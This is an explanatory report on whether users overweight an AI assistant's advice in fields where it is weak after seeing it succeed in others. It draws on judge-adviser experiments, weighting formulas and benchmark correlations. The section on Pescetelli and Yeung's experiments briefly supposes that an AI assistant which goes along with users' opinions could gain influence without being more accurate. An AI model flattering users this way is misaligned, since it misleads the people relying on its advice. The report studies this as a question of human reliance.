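# Whether a strong track record leads people to overweight AI advice in weaker domains

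## What does it mean to give an AI's advice too much weight?

People learn how good an AI system is mainly by using it, and most use it far more for some kinds of task than for others. A system can be accurate in one field and inaccurate in another. People who come to trust it where it is accurate may also trust it where it is inaccurate, and may make worse decisions there than they would have made with less trust in it, or with no AI at all.

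Suppose a programmer with diabetes has used an AI assistant for months to write and repair code, and its answers have nearly always been right. One evening she sends it a photo of a plate of rice and meat and asks how many grams of carbohydrate it contains, because her insulin dose depends on the figure. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (Lian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5's estimates for 150 food items from Singapore, made in August 2025, with a dietitian's calculations from weighed portions. The estimates were off by 8.7 g on average. About 69% were within 10 g of the dietitian's value, a margin that generally has little effect on blood sugar, but errors of around 20 g can matter a good deal. Newer models may do better. Whichever model she uses, though, months of correct code are at best indirect evidence that it can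 estimate carbohydrates accurately.

This unevenness is common. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes systems that are excellent on one request and confidently wrong on another that looks much like it. In this model, the user cares about reliability on the task in front of her but usually sees only coarse signals of overall quality. Those signals can mislead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 6,000 factual questions from six fields, including software engineering, law and health. The top models in the six fields came from three different laboratories, and general capability did not reliably predict how far a model's factual answers could be trusted. The scores are a year old, and the models have since changed.

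The programmer gives the assistant's answer too much weight if she moves further towards it than she should. Psychologists were measuring how far people move towards advice long before language models existed.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

In a judge-adviser experiment, a person (the judge) estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The adviser may be a person or an algorithm. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from experiments of this kind, all of which used some version of the same measure:

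weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the programmer guesses 60 g, the assistant answers 90 g, and she settles on 84 g. She has moved 24 g of the 30 g between her guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 24/30, or 0.8. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 60 g and 1 if she had adopted 90 g.

The measure needs some care. When the advice lies very close to the initial estimate, a trivial revision produces a large ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with AI advisers, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026)

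 reports it beside a pooled fit in which rounds with a wide gap count for more. Averages can also hide what individuals do. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four earlier experiments in which people simply picked one of the two estimates in close to half of all cases. A group average of 0.5 may therefore come from people who meet the adviser halfway, or from a group split between those who adopt the advice and those who ignore it.

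Many decisions don't allow a person to follow advice partway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces how researchers applied the judge-adviser design to AI in a wave of studies from around 2020. Most of these studies used models that predict a label, so they treated reliance as accepting or rejecting the output. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. The restriction to disagreements matters because an observer can't detect reliance when the person already held the AI's answer.

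Suppose the programmer and her assistant disagree on 40 yes-or-no questions, and the assistant is right on 24 of them. She switches to its answer 30 times, so her reliance is 75%. Of those 30 switches, 22 take her to a right answer and 8 to a wrong one. Those 8 are cases of over-reliance, because she followed wrong advice when her original answer was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 13 reported a measure of over-reliance, though not always the same one. An older scoring scheme also counts it as over-reliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the same answer from the AI and keeps it, even though the advice changed nothing.

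But 8 mistakes out of 40 do not show that she relied on the assistant too much. She got 30 of the 40 questions right, and would have got 24 by always following the assistant or 16 by never following it. Someone who could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to follow it every time, and would then accept all 16 wrong answers. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Overweighting means giving advice more weight than its accuracy in the field justifies. It is a fault in a person's general policy, so a single bad outcome cannot establish it.

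### How much weight is right?

For numerical estimates there is an exact answer under simple assumptions. Let the judge's and the adviser's estimates both be unbiased, so that their errors average out to zero, and let the errors be independent. If the judge puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on her own estimate, the mean squared error of the result is

(1 − w)² × σ_judge² + w² × σ_adviser²

where σ is the standard deviation of each party's errors, or roughly their typical size. The value of w that makes this smallest is

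w = σ_judge² / (σ_judge² + σ_adviser²)

Bednarik and Schultze derive the same rule. It implies that the judgments of two equally accurate parties should get equal weight, and that even a poor adviser's judgment should get some, since independent errors partly cancel.

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 in both fields, and the assistant's errors have a standard deviation of 5 in its strong field and 20 in its weak one. The best weight for the assistant's advice is then 100/125, or 0.8, in the strong field and 100/500, or 0.2, in the weak one.

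| Weight on the advice | Mean squared error, strong field | Mean squared error, weak field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 260 |

A user who gives the advice a weight of 0.8 in the strong field and keeps that weight in the weak one ends up with an error of 260, more than three times the lowest she could achieve and well over twice what she would get by ignoring the assistant. The best weight in the weak field is 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, she overweights the advice but still does better than she would without it. Above 0.4, twice the best weight, she would do better to ignore it.

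The example holds the judge's own skill constant, but people's skill usually varies between fields. A programmer may know a lot about code and little about carbohydrates. If her own errors in the weak field had a standard deviation of 40, the best weight for the assistant's advice there would be 1600/2000, or 0.8 again, and her habit from coding would be right. An assistant's poor accuracy in a field therefore does not show that users overweight its advice unless it is compared with their own accuracy.

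Independence is the other assumption that often fails. A user who learned about nutrition from the same websites that fed the model's training may share its mistakes. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the general formula, which goes back to work on combining forecasts by Bates and Granger in 1969. With ρ for the correlation between the two sets of errors, the best weight on the advice is

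w = (σ_judge² − ρ × σ_judge × σ_adviser) / (σ_judge² + σ_adviser² − 2ρ × σ_judge × σ_adviser)

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.8 to 1 in the strong field and falls from 0.2 to 0 in the weak field, because the noisier party's estimate adds no useful information. At higher correlations the noisier party's best weight turns negative, so in the weak field the judge should move away from the advice.

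A user who overlooks the correlation and gives the weak-field advice its "independent" weight of 0.2 gets an error of 112, worse than ignoring it. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who count shared evidence twice, once as their own knowledge and again as the AI's confirmation of it. With this double counting, a weak AI makes decisions worse when human and AI information overlap moderately, even though its recommendations are informative. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that the right weight can differ between fields because of differences in overlap as well as accuracy.

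### Three claims that need different evidence

"People over-trust AI because it is good at other things" runs together three claims.

One effect of a strong track record is that it can raise expectations in other fields. After seeing an AI assistant succeed at code, people may expect it to do better at nutrition than they otherwise would. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict its performance. Some increase may be reasonable, depending on what success in one field implies about another.

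Another possible meaning is that the assistant's record in code makes people rely on it more for nutrition, so that they move further towards its estimates or side with it more often in disagreements. Testing this requires measuring behaviour and comparing people who saw different records in code and then received the same nutrition advice. Without that comparison, a study could not tell whether heavy reliance came from the record in code or from something else, such as laziness or ignorance of nutrition.

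The strongest claim is that people rely on the AI more than would be best for accuracy. Testing it also requires knowing how accurate the assistant and the users are in the second field, and how far their errors overlap. A rise in reliance isn't enough to show overweighting, because people may have given the advice too little weight to begin with. Bailey and colleagues note that people typically move less than halfway toward an adviser's opinion, although halfway would be appropriate if the adviser were equally skilled. This underuse of advice is called egocentric discounting.

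Suppose the programmer and the assistant are equally good at nutrition, with independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 10. The best weight for her to give its advice is 0.5. She starts at 0.3, with a mean squared error of 58. After months of getting good code from the assistant, she moves to 0.45, and her error falls to 50.5, close to the minimum of 50. Her trust in its code has carried over to nutrition and improved her estimates. If the assistant's errors had a standard deviation of 20, the same shift would have raised her error from 85 to about 111, which is worse than the 100 she would get by ignoring the advice. An experiment would have to measure more than the move from 0.3 to 0.45 to distinguish these cases.

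### Trust and reliance

The gap between expectations and behaviour matters because many studies measure trust by questionnaire and only infer reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is acting on its advice or handing it the decision. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes trust from perceived trustworthiness, a person's assessment of the system's qualities. The paper describes mismatches between stated trust and reliance in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either.

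Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it and found it quite low on average, so people who trust a system more do not necessarily depend on it more. This finding is about differences between people and doesn't show whether raising one person's trust would increase that person's reliance.

People may follow an AI assistant's advice even when they consider it unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) offers one explanation, based on interviews with students and recordings of them thinking aloud. The students distrusted AI answers, citing invented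 facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily. Their trust depended on how competent the source seemed, while their reliance depended more on social factors, including the barriers to approaching a human expert. Interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is, but they suggest why people may rely on an assistant they distrust. For example, the programmer may doubt the assistant's figure for her dinner but still use it to set her dose because she has no other figure.

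## How does an adviser's past accuracy change the weight people give its advice?

In experiments within a single field, people give more weight to advisers who seem more accurate. But they tend to give nearly all advice too little weight, and they often misjudge how accurate an adviser has been.

### Too little weight to begin with

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, they then saw an estimate that a computer had drawn at random from those of 50 other students, and they could revise their own. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, with average errors of roughly 50 and 56 years, so roughly equal weighting would have made sense. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, while the best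 weights, which Yaniv calculated for each trial using the true dates, averaged 0.44.

The advice still cut the average error from 56 to 45 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only a few per cent more. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice some weight at all. The error formula predicts this, because small changes in weight have little effect on the error near the best weight, although they have a much larger effect further away.

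Yaniv attributes the low weights to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimates but not the adviser's. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their own estimates. The more accurate half of the participants did discount it more, giving it a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

### Gaining and losing a reputation

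Participants in Yaniv's 2004 experiment could not have learned much about their advisers, because they met a different one on each question and never saw the correct dates. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had looked at how advisers acquire a reputation. Three of their studies measured the weight people gave to advice, and a fourth measured what they would pay for it. In the first study, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could track how accurate the advice was. They gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but they discounted both. The 2004 experiment gave similar results without feedback, which suggests that feedback does not by itself eliminate the discounting.

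Reputations formed quickly, and Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. They connected this with the negativity effect, the tendency to give bad information about someone more weight than good information.

People can be right to lose more trust in an adviser after a gross error than they gain after an acceptable answer. Suppose good advisers make a gross error on 5% of questions and poor advisers on 30%. One gross error then multiplies the odds that an adviser is poor by 6. One acceptable answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by only 95/70, or about 1.36, because poor advisers also give acceptable answers most of the time, so it takes about six acceptable answers to offset one gross error.

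This sort of caution should protect people from overweighting bad advice, but only when they notice the errors. The programmer finds out when her code fails to run, but she may never learn that a carbohydrate estimate was 20 g too high. A damaged reputation also doesn't always reduce an adviser's influence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants kept following an assistant they had rated as unreliable.

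### How much a good or bad description matters

The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues covers 346 effect sizes from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). It was 0.48 when experimenters presented the adviser as good, for instance as an expert, 0.37 when they described the adviser in neutral terms, and 0.32 when they presented the adviser as poor.

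Once Bailey and colleagues accounted for the other significant predictors, only information about the adviser's quality predicted how much weight people gave the advice. A bonus for accuracy and the uncertainty of the quantity in question made no separate difference, and the participants' age, gender and culture did not matter either. However, the combined analysis left out the adviser's actual accuracy, because they could code it for only 35% of the effect sizes. Actual accuracy did predict weight when they analysed it alone. The finding therefore shows that impressions of quality matter, but it doesn't rule out a separate influence of actual quality.

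The meta-analysis also could not test some other characteristics of advisers, such as how likeable or trustworthy they seemed. These may affect how much weight people give advice even when they have little to do with accuracy. *Trust is a two-way street* (2025), for example, examines whether people rely more on an adviser who shows trust in them.

A good description of the adviser raised the average weight by 0.11 over a neutral one, while a bad description lowered it by only 0.05. Bailey and colleagues think this agrees with what Yaniv and Kleinberger found, though it looks like the reverse. They think people worry so much about bad advice that they treat an unknown adviser almost as warily as a poor one. Their discussion treats the weights for unknown and poor advisers as equal, though their main analysis does find a difference (p = 0.037). The small drop could also mean that people don't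 discount poor advisers enough.

The range from 0.32 to 0.48 is much narrower than the gap between the best weights for the programmer's assistant, which are 0.8 in its strong field and 0.2 in its weak one. If the advisers in these experiments differed in accuracy as much as the assistant does between fields, people gave too little weight to the good advisers and too much to the poor ones. People can underuse advice on average and still overuse bad advice. The pooled averages don't show whether that happened, because accuracy was unknown for most of the data.

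The overall average may be a little high. Tests for publication bias suggested that some studies with low weights were missing. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice, which pushes the average up.

People relied on advice more when it was harder to tell who was right, which is relevant to how they use advice in fields they know little about. When the adviser was described neutrally, the average weight was 0.35 for quantities with a definite answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts.

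### Ignoring, adopting or blending

These averages combine several responses. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-adviser studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. Their model first estimates whether a person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, and then how far the person moves when compromising. Compromise was the most common response, and outright adoption was fairly rare. The mix of responses varied widely between people and studies, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

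The average weight people give advice can rise even if those who were already compromising move no further. Suppose people decline advice (a weight of 0) 30% of the time, adopt it fully (a weight of 1) 10% of the time, and otherwise compromise with an average weight of 0.48. The overall average is then about 0.39. If a better record persuades them to compromise on half of the occasions when they would have declined, the average rises to 0.46. A strong record might therefore work mainly by getting people to consider the advice. For example, someone who would have ignored a nutrition estimate from an unfamiliar source may consider one from an assistant she knows is good at code.

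### Judging an adviser without seeing the answers

Most of the time, nobody tells people whether the advice they received was right. They can still compare it with what they already think. In two-option questions, if a judge is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

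Better advisers agree more often with any judge who does better than chance. How clearly this shows depends on the judge's own accuracy.

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |

Judges who are guessing learn nothing from whether an adviser agrees with them, but those who are right 90% of the time can tell the two advisers apart fairly soon. Judges can also do better by paying more attention to the questions they feel sure about, if they really are more accurate on those.

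*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) tested whether people learn this way. Participants judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, saw the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then change their answer and their confidence in it. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Half of the 46 participants in the first experiment heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

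Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. The more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers, even in the group without feedback. That group also tended to rate them as more competent, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So people can learn something about an adviser's accuracy without seeing the correct answers, at least when the adviser's errors are independent of their own.

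In the second experiment, the advisers' errors were not independent of the participant's. One of the accurate advisers agreed with the participant on only about 6 questions in 10, because it was usually right where the participant was wrong. One of the inaccurate advisers agreed on about 8 in 10, because it repeated most of the participant's mistakes. The accurate adviser was more useful, but participants without feedback rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how far these participants followed the advice, but agreement had a larger one.

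With feedback, participants rated advisers mainly on accuracy. But when two advisers were equally accurate, they still gave higher ratings to the one that agreed with them more, and followed its advice more. An AI assistant that tends to go along with its users' opinions could therefore gain influence without being more accurate.

In the third experiment, all three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more often when the participant was right and confident, another agreed more often when the participant was right but unsure, and the last one's agreement did not depend on confidence. Without feedback, participants preferred the adviser who agreed with their confident answers to the one whose agreement did not depend on confidence. With feedback, the order partly reversed, and participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser who supported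 them when they were unsure, which was also the more informative one. The theory predicted that this adviser would get the lowest ratings without feedback, but it did not, and the difference between its ratings and those of the adviser who agreed with confident answers was not statistically reliable.

When advice is a number, people can also judge it by how far it is from their own answer. In Yaniv's second study, 48 participants received advice that was near to, moderately far from or very far from their first estimate of a date. The more knowledgeable half gave this advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, respectively. The less knowledgeable half gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline. Yaniv suggests that knowledgeable people take a large disagreement as a sign that the adviser is wrong, while less knowledgeable people doubt their own estimate.

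Advice from fellow students reduced the less knowledgeable participants' average error by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable participants. But the students' estimates were reasonable. Someone who cannot tell a strange answer from a sensible one would have little protection against a poor adviser, and people who ask an AI about a field they don't know are often in this position.

### Learning from the adviser

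People partly notice bad advice, but they underestimate how bad it is. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate the air distances between European capitals. In their third experiment, each of 160 students received advice from either the best or the worst of 76 people who had done the task before. The best adviser's estimates were off by 22% on average and the worst adviser's by 146%. Half of the students knew their adviser's rank.

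| | Actual average error | Students' guess, rank known | Students' guess, rank unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adviser | 22% | 22% | 37% |
| Worst adviser | 146% | 58% | 49% |

Students who didn't know the ranks saw a difference in the right direction but estimated it at 12 percentage points, when it was 124. Even those who knew their adviser had come last guessed well under half the true error. The same thing happened in an earlier experiment in which students estimated the weight of objects such as a hammer. The worst adviser was off by 523%, and students who knew this person had ranked last of 61 guessed an error of 134%.

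Schultze and colleagues mainly tested whether advice improves people's own later estimates, made before they see any advice on the new question, and found that it did. Among students with the best adviser, the average error of these first estimates fell from 68% to 32% when they knew the adviser's rank and from 56% to 37% when they did not. Students with the worst adviser neither improved nor got significantly worse. Across the three experiments, this learning accounted for at least three-quarters of the total benefit of good advice, and moving towards the advice on the question at hand accounted for the rest. People probably learned by using the adviser's estimates to correct a general tendency to guess too high or too low.

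The weight of advice doesn't capture this kind of influence, because it is measured from a first estimate that earlier advice has already shaped. Someone who has worked with an adviser for a long time may adjust each estimate only slightly after hearing the advice, even though most of her opinion came from the adviser. Her errors will also come to resemble the adviser's, so the two will agree more often. Schultze and colleagues did not test whether more frequent agreement raises trust, but the results of Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that it could, whether or not that trust is warranted.

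### Algorithms with a stated accuracy

Algorithms often come with a published accuracy figure, which human advisers rarely have. The developer usually measures it on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments on how laypeople use such a figure once they can also observe the model's performance. They recorded how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's, and asked them how much they trusted it.

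Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and what they observed could change the effect of the stated figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) later showed people several signs of a model's performance together, including its confidence, in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. These studies used predictive models from before AI chatbots became widespread, but the problem participants faced is still common.

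How much weight a user should give a model's stated accuracy, relative to the accuracy she observes, depends on how closely the developer's test cases resemble her own. Suppose a model has a stated accuracy of 90%, and a user then sees it get 14 of 20 predictions right. If she treats the stated figure as equivalent to having watched 100 cases like her own, she should now estimate its accuracy at (90 + 14)/120, or 87%. If the test cases were less like hers, she might treat the figure as equivalent to only 10 cases, and her estimate should then be (9 + 14)/30, or 77%. Both estimates use the stated and observed accuracy, so a finding that people respond to both figures does not show that they weigh them correctly.

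A single accuracy figure can also hide poor performance on the one type of case a particular user brings to the model. Developers can publish separate figures for each field, but people may not use these well even if they respond to an overall score.

These experiments show that people respond to an adviser's record, or to their impression of it, when the questions stay similar. Yaniv's participants answered questions about dates throughout, and Pescetelli and Yeung's compared boxes of dots. Schultze and colleagues found learning from one distance to another, or from one object's weight to another's. None of these experiments had people learn about an adviser in one field and then take its advice in a second. When the programmer asks about nutrition instead of code, she loses both the quick feedback and the knowledge that helped her judge the assistant, and its record in code may be the main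 evidence she has left.

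## How much should success in one field count in another?

It is rational to give success in one field some weight in another, because advisers who do well in one field often do well in others. The programmer therefore has some reason to expect better nutrition advice from an assistant that writes good code than from one that writes bad code. The size of the difference depends mainly on how closely the two abilities are correlated, how hard the second field is and how much of the record was luck.

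### A benchmark for carryover

In a hypothetical population of advisers, true accuracy varies in two fields, A and B. Accuracy in A has mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, accuracy in B has mean μ_B and standard deviation σ_B, and the correlation between the two across advisers is ρ. A user has seen one adviser's record in A, a score of x, but none of its work in B.

The record reflects luck as well as ability. Its reliability, r, is the share of the variation in records that comes from real differences between advisers:

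r = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_luck²)

An adviser with an outstanding record has probably been somewhat lucky, so the best estimate of its true accuracy in A lies between the average and the record:

expected accuracy in A = μ_A + r × (x − μ_A)

If ability in B rises in a straight line with ability in A, each point above average in A is worth ρ(σ_B/σ_A) points above average in B. Combining the two steps gives the benchmark:

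expected accuracy in B = μ_B + ρ(σ_B/σ_A) × r × (x − μ_A)

Suppose advisers are right on average 75% of the time in field A and 60% in field B, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each. Suppose also that the correlation between accuracy in the two fields (ρ) is 0.5 and the reliability of the track record (r) is 0.8. An adviser with a record of 95% in A is 20 points above average. About 16 of those points probably reflect real skill, and half of those carry over to B, so the user should expect the adviser to be right 68% of the time in B.

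Someone who applied the full score from A to B would expect 95%, while someone who ignored the record in A would expect 60%. Some experiments with AI advice treat ignoring the record as the rational standard, but that is right only if the record in A carries no information about B.

Of the 27 points between 95% and 68%, 15 come from overlooking that nutrition is harder, 4 from overlooking luck, and 8 from treating the two abilities as perfectly correlated. A person who expects 95% may therefore understand that coding and nutrition are different skills but not know how badly advisers in general do at nutrition.

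Overestimating or underestimating an adviser's accuracy can lead to bad decisions. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, a person who disagrees with an adviser does best to side with whichever of them is right more often. A user who is right 80% of the time in field B should overrule this adviser, but would defer to it if she expected it to be right 95% of the time. A user who is right 64% of the time should defer to it, but would overrule it if she expected it to be right only 60% of the time.

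A longer record raises the expected accuracy in B only a little. With these numbers, a record needs about 75 checked answers to reach a reliability of 0.8. If the adviser had scored 95% on only 20 answers, the reliability would be about 0.5 and the expected accuracy in B about 65%. The same score on many thousands of answers would raise the expected accuracy only to 70%.

### Evidence from the second field

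A record in A also leaves a lot of uncertainty about performance in B. In the example, the standard deviation of the user's estimate falls only from 10 points to about 9. A modest number of checked answers in B should therefore count for more than the record in A.

Suppose the user checks some of the adviser's answers in B and finds that half are right. The table compares what she should now expect with what she should expect if she had never seen the record in A.

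| Checked answers in B | Expected accuracy in B, with a 95% record in A | Expected accuracy in B, no record in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 60% |
| 20 | 60.8% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| 500 | 51.0% | 50.5% |

The record in A is worth 8 points at the start, about 5 after 20 checked answers and about 2 after 100. Someone who still gives it 8 points after 100 is overweighting it.

The evidence in B can come from other people's tests as well as the user's own checks. The test of ChatGPT-5 on 150 food items is probably better evidence about the programmer's assistant's carbohydrate estimates than months of working code, even though her assistant may be a newer model. She could also weigh a few meals and work out the figures herself.

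### How closely AI abilities go together

For language models, the closest thing to an estimate of ρ comes from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Replacing 0.5 in the example with 0.79 and 0.68 gives expected accuracies of about 73% and 71%, so on these figures it makes surprisingly little difference whether B resembles A.

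Several other analyses also found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.56 for an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Each benchmark loaded above 0.76 on that factor, so if the benchmarks share nothing else, any two should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

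Researchers disagree about how many abilities underlie the scores. Burnell and colleagues identified three (language modelling, comprehension and reasoning), while Ilić and Gignac found one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. *One Capability or Many?* notes that the result also depends on the statistical rule for deciding how many factors to keep. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one large component explained most of the pattern. A second, borderline component distinguished models that are good at agentic tasks, where they act over many steps, but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. Users don't need to resolve this dispute, because they only need to know how well one ability predicts another.

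Other results suggest that ρ can be low. *ReLE* (2026) tested Chinese language models on 22 dimensions and concluded that performance in one domain, such as language, poorly predicts performance in another, such as reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. This comparison is close to the programmer's situation, but the paper required only five models for each pair of benchmarks, and a correlation from so few could easily be far from the true one. In the same paper, however, a single component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, including HumanEval.

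The high correlations probably overstate how much most users can infer from one field about another. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. But the programmer already knows that her assistant is recent. She wants to know whether its good code makes it likely to give better nutrition advice than other recent models.

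A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a score in any field is the sum of a general level, shared by all fields, and a part specific to that field. Across AI models of all ages, suppose the general level has a variance of 70 and each specific part has a variance of 30. Scores in two fields then correlate at 70/100, or 0.7. Among models released within a few months of each other, the general level might have half the standard deviation, and so a variance of 17.5. If the specific variance stays at 30, the correlation falls to 17.5/47.5, or 0.37. With that correlation, the expected accuracy in the earlier example is 66%.

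For a recent model, the formula should use the averages of recent models, which already include most of the general progress. The record also becomes less reliable, because recent models differ less from one another and luck accounts for more of the variation in their records. The programmer may therefore learn little from months of good code that she couldn't have guessed from the assistant's release date.

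In the example, expecting 95% is too optimistic whatever the value of ρ. Even a perfect correlation would give only 76%, because B is harder and the record is partly due to luck.

### High correlations and uneven profiles

Scores in different fields correlate at 0.7, even though a single model can be much better in one field than in another. Both can be true because the correlation measures how models compare with each other, not how much one model's scores differ between fields.

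| | Accuracy in field A | Accuracy in field B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 50% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 60% |

Here the correlation is perfect, but every model is 30 points worse in B than in A. Someone who knows that Model 3 is the best in A can be sure that it is also the best in B, but it is still wrong 40% of the time there. In the formula, the gap between μ_A and μ_B reflects this unevenness, and ρ does not measure it.

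*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems. The systems differed in overall level, with two Gemini 3 models at the top, but they had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. In nearly all of them, language and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions and keeping track of objects were among the weakest.

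The case is more awkward when all models are about equally poor in B. Then σ_B is close to zero, so any record in A should add almost nothing, whatever the value of ρ. Benchmark correlations are not much help in spotting such a field, because when models hardly differ in B, their scores there vary mostly by luck and so correlate little with their scores in A.

### Proofs and research proposals

Mathematics is now one of AI's strongest fields. In November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof came via Anthropic's Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

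*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different skill, judging which research is worth doing. Models had to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time.

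The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none did reliably better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leaders on general agentic benchmarks.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are rough. A model that guessed would score within about 10 points of 50% most of the time. The original test had 19 models, and if all of them had guessed, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's lead could therefore be luck, though its score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. Bad luck could also explain a score somewhat below 50%.

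The human figure of 77% describes considered judgments on the clearer cases, so it doesn't show that any researcher at first glance beats any model. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, and agreement rose clearly above chance only after they had talked and only where they felt strongly confident. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

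Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A better prompt might therefore close part of the gap.

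Even so, a researcher who asks one of these models to choose between two proposals should give very little weight to its performance in mathematics. Suppose models average 50% accuracy on this task, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with 10 points in mathematics. With a correlation of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.8, a model that scores 20 points above average in mathematics should choose correctly about 52% of the time.

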